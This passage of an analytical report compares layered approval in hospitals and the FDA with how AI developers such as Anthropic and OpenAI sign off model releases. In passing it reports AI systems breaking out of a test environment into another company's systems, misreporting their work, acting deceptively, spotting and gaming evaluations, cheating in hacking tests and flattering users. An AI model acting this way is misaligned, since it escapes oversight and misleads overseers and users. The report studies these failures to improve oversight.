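The simplest rule is to bar the final decision-maker from approving a proposal that an earlier stage rejected. This makes sense when a false approval is much worse than a false rejection. An institution that wants to keep this power can require written reasons, notice to a higher body, a delay or a second signature.

Marks explained each Elevidys decision in a memo, so anyone can compare the 2023 warning about older children with the 2024 approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committees for the 21st Century Recommendations Toolkit* calls for guidance on how the FDA should explain its decisions to advisers who disagree. The decision-maker should respond in writing to each of the reviewers' main objections, since a general argument for approval can leave out the hardest ones. Even so, reasons written after the decision only weakly restrain the power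 to override.

Notifying a higher body of an override takes little effort, and it prevents what happened before the *Challenger* launch, when the top officials never heard about the engineers' objections. The notice has to arrive before the override takes effect and include the objections in the reviewers' own words. After the FDA approved aducanumab, the agency's internal review recommended briefing office directors on such disagreements before the advisory committee meets. Notice does little good if the higher body is just as eager for the approval as whoever is overriding the reviewers.

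A delay allows time for missing evidence to arrive, as Baylor's second letter about Christopher Duntsch did. It can also do serious harm, because a boy with Duchenne may lose the ability to walk while he waits. The delay should therefore be short and have a purpose, such as giving the committee 30 days to consider any new argument. With aducanumab, the advisers would then have been asked the question about amyloid. In an emergency, the override could take effect immediately but expire unless the committee confirms it.

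There is a strong case for requiring a second signature to override a rejection. The committee in the example rejects 35 unsafe surgeons and 95 safe ones, so 27 percent of the surgeons it rejects are unsafe, compared with 5 percent of all applicants. If one person can override a rejection, 10.5 of these unsafe surgeons and 85.5 of the safe ones are approved. If two people must independently agree, the numbers fall to about 3 and 77. The second signature is worthwhile if a false approval is at least 1.2 times as bad as a false rejection, whereas a second reviewer for every applicant is worthwhile only if it is at least 8 times as bad.

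Requiring a second person's agreement works only if that person is free to refuse, so a deputy who signs for a boss is a poor choice. Personal responsibility may help. An FDA official who signs an approval certifies that the drug meets the legal standard and can face an investigation if it later proves unsafe. At least two people have declined to sign because they took that responsibility seriously.

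Hospitals may have these safeguards the wrong way round. PeaceHealth Southwest Medical Center requires board members to consult both committee chairs before a veto. This protects good surgeons, but a hospital should require at least as much before its board approves a surgeon the committee rejected. It should also monitor those surgeons more closely. In the example, if one signature is enough to overturn a rejection, 11 percent of the surgeons approved this way would be unsafe, compared with 1.7 percent of those the committee approved.

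## How AI developers approve a model release

The most capable AI models could help people build weapons or attack computer networks, so several developers have published safety frameworks that set out how they test models for severe risks and decide whether to release them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest grades for their frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision, while Anthropic's chief executive shares it with one member of staff. Neither company gives a committee of safety reviewers the power to block a release.

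| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Internal experts assess the risks and draft a risk report | Staff report on what the model can do and on its safeguards |
| Committee | None, but other staff and usually some outsiders criticize the draft | The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation |
| Decision record | The risk report, which Anthropic publishes with redactions every 3 to 6 months | The group's decision and reasoning, and a written justification for accepting the risk |
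| Final decision-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designee |
| Board's role | Hears afterward, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust; both must approve if the case leans heavily on risks that other developers already pose | Oversees through a committee and can reverse a decision |

### Anthropic: critics but no committee

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, the fourth update since a complete rewrite in February. The policy's main document is the risk report, which, like a safety case, sets out the dangers, the evidence about what the models can do and the protections in place. It also has to explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

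Anthropic's experts draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks some trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors.

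Before the *Challenger* launch, the top officials never learned of the engineers' objections. Sending the criticism up with the report should prevent a similar failure. But the critics don't have to meet or vote, and the two decision-makers don't have to answer them in writing. The procedure is therefore more like a hospital's process for granting temporary privileges than its full review, because several people look at the case but no committee has to deliberate.

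The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. If a release needs both signatures, the officer's works as a second stage in series. However, the officer is a member of staff, so this signature probably adds less protection than one from somebody the chief executive does not manage.

Anthropic has an escalation rule for the argument that a model, though dangerous, adds little to the danger from models other companies have already released. If this argument plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The rule makes sense because any developer under competitive pressure will find the argument tempting, and it could justify almost any release if every developer used it. The rule's weakness is that the policy doesn't name anyone to judge whether the argument has played a major role, and the people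 who write and approve the report have some control over how much it appears to matter. Loan officers at the European bank had similar control over which side of the cut-off an application fell on.

### Reports that come after the release

Anthropic publishes a risk report every 3 to 6 months, not with each new model. Each report covers all the models the company has released to the public by a given date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If a report published on January 31 covers models released by January 1, a model released on January 2 might not appear in a full report until the end of July, after nearly seven months of public use.

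Anthropic has a faster track for models it considers significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public. When it releases such a model, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks. However, the policy sets out drafting, criticism and sign-off steps only for full reports. For ordinary releases, its main safeguard is that the officer's job includes approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions" based on the company's risk assessments. On paper, a release between two reports could therefore be close to single-reviewer approval, though Anthropic may well have other internal checks outside the policy.

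Scrutiny can come later for models that only Anthropic's staff use. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or of automating research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In its next risk report, it must also discuss how it decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Few of the hospitals' procedures include a similar review of past decisions. Anthropic could learn a lot about its own judgment from this review, but the review cannot protect anyone during the first month.

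### When Anthropic needs an outside reviewer

Anthropic must get an external review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review at any time.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. Version 3.4 clarified that a model does not meet the second test if progress is steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. External review could therefore remain optional while AI did much of the company's research.

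It is also difficult to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out required more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). A company that decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold that triggers outside review has a conflict of interest, even if everyone involved is honest.

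The rules for choosing reviewers are better. The Trust has to approve the reviewers. Neither the reviewing organization nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. These rules would have excluded one of Christopher Duntsch's referees, who had invested in his company. Reviewers see nearly everything and can publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

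External reviewers receive the report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their public comments within 30 days. The company is trying to move toward finishing the external review before the board and the Trust review the report, and may require this later. The change would matter most when those two bodies must give their approval, because at present they could vote before the external reviewers have finished reading.

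Anthropic has two other checks on whether it follows its own procedure. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, so there is a fair chance that one of them will recognize a misleading claim, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company kept its main procedural commitments, though not whether its decisions were right. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy and found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The second problem is more serious, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe to everyone who reads the report.

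### OpenAI: a committee that advises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to full layered review. It covers three dangerous abilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High threshold, where a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, where it could create a new one.

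Before a release, staff run automated tests and put the results in a capabilities report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for a deeper study first, such as a laboratory trial or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also considers a safeguards report, which covers how the harm could happen, how well each protection works, how much risk remains and any notable limits of the evidence.

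The group can then recommend the release, request more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. None of these options is an outright rejection, but demanding a safeguard that nobody knows how to build would have the same effect. The framework also asks the group to make its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which might make the group hesitate to ask for more evidence.

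All the recommendations go to the chief executive or a designee, who decides whether to release the model and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it. But the framework does not require the company to wait for the board before release, so a reversal might come after people have started using the model. If the company has let anyone download the model, it cannot be fully withdrawn.

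OpenAI's advisory group is not very independent of the chief executive it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. A recommendation presented to the chief executive as the committee's could therefore be the view of one person the chief executive chose. The framework does not require a private vote or a record of dissent, but OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

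If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision, whereas the FDA chooses which drugs its advisers see. This rule protects the group's role, but OpenAI's leadership can also make a decision without the group's participation, which considerably weakens the protection.

OpenAI has a looser rule than Anthropic for arguments based on what other developers do. If a competitor releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information showing that they are. The announcement would let outsiders object, but the board does not have to approve the change.

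### A justification that can expire

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. Unlike the hospitals' policies, it requires a written justification whenever the company accepts a model's risks. The justification must include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it "may no longer hold."

The justification for a release can list the conditions that would invalidate it, much like the entry in Dr. Ames's decision record on what would reverse her approval. Suppose OpenAI approves the release of a model that is good at finding security flaws, on the grounds that its filters stop nearly all attempts at misuse. The justification could state that it no longer holds if outsiders find a reliable way around the filters, or if the company connects the model to new tools. Someone could then check each condition every month.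 A vague condition, such as "a material change in risk," would be almost useless because people could keep arguing about whether it had been met.

The document is less strict about what happens next. For models covered by European law, OpenAI updates its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, the model is similarly safe or safer, or a more capable model is due in less than a month. The last exception is a little odd, since people may keep using the old model after the new one arrives.

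The two OpenAI documents also define severe harm differently. The *Preparedness Framework* covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document's definition includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model could therefore raise no concern under the *Preparedness Framework* and still need a justification under the newer document, which refers readers to the framework for details of who decides.

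### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI is changing its procedure. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The following month OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The old text requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, but does not otherwise provide for such a model. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI announced the first model to reach that level.

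Late that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the largest runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify this. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because rigorous arguments are harder to make about AI models than about aircraft or nuclear plants.

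By November OpenAI had divided a model's life into research, use by its own employees and release to outsiders. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. This is a clear improvement, because a model can do harm before the public uses it. But the company's determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* has the group review every release the framework covers. The blog post may just be loosely worded, or the group's review may have become optional for some decisions. The new framework should settle which is true.

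In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to concerns about whether the model would stay within its authority and report accurately on its work. OpenAI did not say in its public explanation whether the advisory group, the chief executive or someone else stopped the release.

It is also unclear how much the first stage has changed. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). This matters for the advisory group because a committee that depends on the company's internal reports can judge only what someone has had the time and independence to investigate.

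### Assessors inside the company

In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organizations begin work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR is studying alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is analyzing models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

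These assessors investigate and publish reports, but they are not a stage in approving a release. They therefore improve the evidence available to the person who decides more than they restrain that person. This could still be very useful, because they can see unreleased models, training data and source code, and a recommender who knows that someone else will examine the same evidence has less reason to leave things out.

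Their access to people is narrower. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

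The publication terms are a reasonable compromise in some respects. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but it cannot request the removal of a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. A rule like that would have helped Kadlec's credentials committee by putting Lakeview's silence about the anesthesiologist on the record.

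The restriction on informal conversations is harder to defend. A nervous employee may be the only person who knows that a test went wrong. If such employees have to go through the company first, many warnings will probably never reach the assessors.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

For other developers, it can be unclear who makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of executive leadership. They recommend that the company specify clearly who has authority to make decisions, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. If the decision-maker is not named, a worried engineer does not know whom to convince, and after an accident each group can believe that another had approved the model, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case.

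Meta's framework is fuller than its previous one and gives more detail on how the company identifies risks, but the index finds that it still needs a way to audit whether Meta follows it. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure that connects a dangerous test result to the release decision, so they consider the company's thresholds effectively non-binding. Even good tests do not serve as a review stage if nobody is required to act on the results.

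In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an earlier and more detailed assessment by the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft 25 percent for having an executive risk officer, because its framework mentions a similar role without describing it in detail. Most of the 12 companies scored lower, with a median of zero, and only Anthropic, with 75 percent, documented such a position well.

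### What the ratings measure

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

The gap between best and typical practice was widest for governance, where the combined best practices would have earned 75 percent and the median score was 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still have to invent good ways to analyze AI risks. If so, governance is the easiest part to fix, because naming a decision-maker or hiring an internal auditor doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored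 zero on internal audit.

The Future of Life Institute's index used a panel of seven experts, who graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026:

| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | F |

The governance grade covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers, so it is only partly about who approves a release. (The panel graded sign-off procedures mainly under safety frameworks.)

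Both assessments rank Anthropic first, although OpenAI has a standing committee and Anthropic does not. Anthropic has other strengths, so the ranking may be fair, but a high rating does not mean that a company uses layered review. Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that companies may not do what they commit to in writing. Their scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework. Neither assessment tested whether a procedure catches dangerous models, which would require something like the invented files suggested earlier for credentials committees.

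The index's main recommendation on OpenAI's procedure is to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. Taken literally, this would also stop the chief executive from holding back a model the group had cleared, which would make releases less safe. A better rule would keep that veto and remove only the power to release a model over the group's objection. If the group is reasonably accurate, the models it objects to are the most likely to be unsafe.

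Even a rule that stops the chief executive from overruling an objection would achieve little while leadership appoints the group and its chair, because the chief executive could choose a more agreeable chair the following year. To prevent this, the board would have to appoint the group and its chair for longer terms, and the group's members would have to vote.

### Why executives keep the decision

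The published policies contain few direct arguments for leaving the decision with executives. OpenAI's clearest argument is that its advisory group should not be able to "filibuster," or block a decision by never finishing its review. This is a fair concern, especially when a danger develops quickly and the company has to respond at once. But it only justifies acting when the group has not responded, and doesn't justify overriding an objection. A deadline would solve the problem. For example, if the group has not responded within two weeks, the decision could pass to the board's safety committee.

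In 2024 Anthropic stopped having its board approve tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. This reason is persuasive for tests, which researchers may revise every few weeks, but less so for releases of the most capable models, which are rarer and matter more.

Its broader argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Whether to release a model then depends partly on what competitors are doing, and executives may know more about that than safety reviewers do. This argument has some merit. But Anthropic requires its board and the Trust to approve decisions that rely on it, so under the company's own rules it is not a good reason for executives to decide alone.

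Anthropic also writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and which cases are adequate. Its disagreement with critics is therefore partly about timing. It points out that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for reviewing risk reports, and treats external review as an experiment. In GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, AI governance researchers welcome the risk reports but note that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. The researchers think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but worry that others will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

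One argument for having the chief executive decide, which the companies do not make, is that the chief executive controls the budget and can pay for another safeguard instead of just refusing a release. It is also clear whom to blame. But the chief executive also answers for revenue and for keeping up with competitors, whereas the European bank did not pay its risk managers by the volume of loans. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's has rules on how internal reviewers are paid. Employees of AI companies often hold shares, so internal reviewers may have much the same financial interest in a release as the chief executive. Anthropic bars financial interests only for its external reviewers.

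### What the law adds

The law mostly requires developers to write down a procedure and follow it. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Neither law requires a regulator to approve a model before its release.

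OpenAI provides its models in the EU through an Irish subsidiary, and European law gives that subsidiary's board a formal role in overseeing systemic risk there. OpenAI's framework does not explicitly give the Irish board the power to stop a release.

In California, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. As with the hospital bylaws in the *Darling* case, a company's own rules can be used against it. This encourages vague commitments, because a promise to consult experts "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to hold a committee vote before every release. Stelling and colleagues found such wording throughout the frameworks, often for the most important decisions, such as whether to pause development. A large developer probably worries less about a fine of this size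 than about the bad publicity, but the fine still gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording. Regulators could remove this incentive by requiring every framework to include a few things, starting with the name of the final decision-maker and what happens when the safety reviewers object.

The US government has also become involved in release decisions. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. That same month, though, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release, and OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. Lawfare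 concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. OpenAI has also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under a White House accord, and it cites this agreement as one reason it gave the four assessors access.

Government access could add a reviewer who does not work for the developer and earns nothing from the release, which is what the companies' own procedures most lack. But 30 days is an upper limit, so the government may have much less time to test a model. The Commerce Department cited national security, and a reviewer who mainly looks for military dangers may pay less attention to a model that misleads its users. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer could also release a model that no government tester has seen.

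## Whether documented committee review transfers to AI release decisions

A second approval worked at the European bank partly because the risk managers gained nothing from a bad loan and had the power to stop it. Breast screening programs could improve their rules because later tests showed which women had cancer. A committee that approves AI models would similarly need evidence that its members gather separately, somebody with a reason to object, an agreed standard, feedback on past decisions, enough time, and a final decision-maker who cannot ignore the result. AI developers could create most of these conditions, though feedback is the hardest to provide.

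### How long it would take to find out

Suppose one developer lets a single reviewer approve its releases and another requires two reviewers in series. As in the earlier example, the single reviewer misses 30 percent of unsafe cases, and the two together miss 9 percent if their errors are independent. This is a large difference, but an outsider who compared the two developers would need many unsafe models to detect it. For a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of unsafe models needed under each process is

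n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.09 and p̄ is their average. The answer is about 55. If each developer proposes ten releases a year and 5 percent are unsafe, each sees one unsafe model every two years, so the comparison takes about 110 years.

Pooling cases from five developers using each process would shorten the comparison to 22 years, but that is still too long, because models change so fast that the early cases would be weak evidence about the later ones. The comparison would take much longer if reviewers shared blind spots. In the earlier example, where every reviewer approved a fifth of the unsafe surgeons because their files were spotless, the second stage cut the share missed only from 30 to about 21 percent. Detecting an improvement that small would take about 385 unsafe models under each process, or 770 years.

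A clean record is weak evidence that a developer's process works, because review by either one or two people would probably produce one. With ten proposed releases in a year, the chance of approving no unsafe model is about 86 percent with the single reviewer and 96 percent with two.

These calculations also assume that somebody eventually learns which models were unsafe. Users may notice an irritating fault in a chatbot within days, but the public might not learn for years that a model helped somebody prepare a weapon.

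A developer can get faster answers by giving the committee and the single reviewer the same release files, some with planted faults, such as a summary that does not match the test data. About 58 flawed files would be enough if the two processes make unrelated errors. If the test also included 58 sound files and each of six committee members spent two hours on every file, the committee would need about 1,400 hours, less than one employee works in a year. The test would only measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of faults the developer planted, but that is still far more than anyone knows now.

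Committee members can also forecast events that will happen soon. Before each release, they could each write down the chance that outsiders will find a reliable way around the safeguards within 30 days, or that the company will have to withdraw the model. With ten such questions per release, a member would make 100 forecasts in a year, whereas a small hospital might need many years to collect that many. (Forecasts about the same model are related, so 100 of them are worth somewhat less than 100 forecasts about different surgeons.)

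### What counts as safe enough

A credentials committee can compare a surgeon's complication rate with her department's, but AI reviewers have less to compare a model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that developers mostly judge risk by whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Some treat reaching a threshold as a reason not to release the model, while others treat it as a signal to add particular safeguards. Developers also often leave no safety margin for errors in the tests. In American aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

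Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers tend to judge each danger separately, without explaining how to add them up. A committee that accepts a 2 percent chance of disaster from each of five unrelated dangers has accepted a nearly 10 percent chance overall, perhaps without intending to.

At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, Speaker Julie Menin asked AI company representatives to quantify the worst-case risk. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* quotes Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, as replying, "I don't know." Dwyer added that a 1, 10 or 20 percent chance of catastrophe would all be unacceptable. Google's representative, Alice Friend, said there is no sufficiently rigorous scientific basis for putting precise probabilities on some catastrophic risks, according to ABC Color's *Las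 empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). Anthropic's Logan Graham replied that his company does publish estimates of how likely certain threats are, but called the work intricate.

A reviewer cannot base a decision on a standard that treats even a 1 percent risk as too much if nobody can tell whether the risk is above or below 1 percent. Menin also asked the companies to promise under oath not to release a model that failed either an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the companies had not chosen. Dwyer answered that OpenAI would not launch models it did not consider safe, which leaves the judgment with OpenAI.

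A developer can still reject a model without having a precise standard. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release it in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done in some tests and that it showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor.

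Shelving a flagship model just before a developer conference is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI's process is more than a formality. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, later told British members of Parliament that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment, as quoted in LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. His explanation is compatible with Jain's but has a different emphasis. Unless OpenAI explains exactly what standard the model had to meet, outsiders can't tell whether it narrowly failed one test or clearly failed several, and other developers can't apply the same standard to their own models.

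### Reviewers who read the same results

Developers can copy AI models, which gives the models a big advantage over surgeons as subjects of review. Three teams could test the same model at the same time, each with its own methods and without knowing what the others had found. A committee that reads a single set of test results gives up this advantage.

A committee whose members rely on the same tests is also vulnerable to any fault in those tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, every committee member sees the same reassuring result. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, researchers gave the model very hard hacking tasks and left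 tempting opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a second team running tests with its own secret traps would add much more than a second reviewer reading the same results.

Tests can omit the relevant fault, as they did for OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and endorsed harmful ideas, and the company withdrew it within days.

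According to OpenAI's later account of the decision, the automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) during hands-on testing. Staff had discussed that risk for a while, but the release tests did not measure it. OpenAI had to choose between favorable test results and a few people's unease, and it released the update.

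The testers did fairly well to partly notice the fault, but nothing else in the review file measured it. The fault may even have improved the A/B test results, because people who enjoy flattery probably give it good ratings. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the results of the automated evaluations and A/B tests override the testers' judgment.

OpenAI could have acted on the testers' unease without treating it as decisive. Suppose that 5 percent of updates are bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the bad ones and 20 percent of the good ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance that the update is bad rises from 5 to about 17 percent. That is too low to justify rejecting the update, but easily high enough to justify another few days of testing.

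After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Franzen reported that it also promised to block releases over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality. Outsiders still do not know who made the decision, how many testers were uneasy, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. The last of these matters most because it determines how much weight the testers' unease deserved.

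Having more departments review a decision does not by itself prevent harmful approvals. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

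The document set general rules rather than deciding whether to release a particular model, but several departments had approved something they plainly should not have. Outsiders cannot tell how this happened. The document was more than 200 pages long, so perhaps nobody read the passages closely. Each department may have checked only what concerned it, or somebody may have objected and been overruled. A record of who was responsible for which pages, and of any dissent, would have made it possible to tell these explanations apart.

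### A board that never saw the case

A committee can only find faults in the cases it receives. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. In 2022, Microsoft did not get the board's approval before testing a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early version of GPT-4.

Kevin Roose reported this in a New York Times story that JL (2024) reposted, using information from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's governance division. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, then investigated further and confirmed that they had. According to Kokotajlo, the safety board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Microsoft said the tests later received approval.

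The review process failed before its first stage because Microsoft could start the tests without the safety board's approval. The board's later approval could not protect the Indian users who had already been exposed to them. OpenAI had advised against the tests, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an investigation by The New Yorker. It is unclear whether the board had the power to stop Microsoft, or what it knew when it approved the tests.

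OpenAI's directors also received incomplete information. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on insider accounts, says that Altman, the chief executive, told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that the joint board had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the tests in India.

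Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a 2026 lawsuit that Altman had once wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

Some of these accounts come from people who were in conflict with Altman, and outsiders have not seen the boards' minutes. But a decision record would have settled both questions quickly. The directors could have read which enhancements the safety board had approved, and Murati could have asked to see the legal team's written clearance.

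### Deadlines and shares

Staff had nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its original launch in 2024, according to people familiar with the situation cited by Fortune (2024). The procedure suggested earlier for a credentials committee takes about a week after members receive the findings, which would leave a developer about two of those nine days for the tests. Deliberation is therefore fairly quick, and the bigger problem is doing good tests before a fixed date.

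A warning can also reach the right people and still fail because of a deadline. Unlike the officials who approved the *Challenger* launch, OpenAI's top executives apparently heard about a problem and went ahead anyway. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a short version of a New York Times story, describes emails that two employees sent the executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no security measures.

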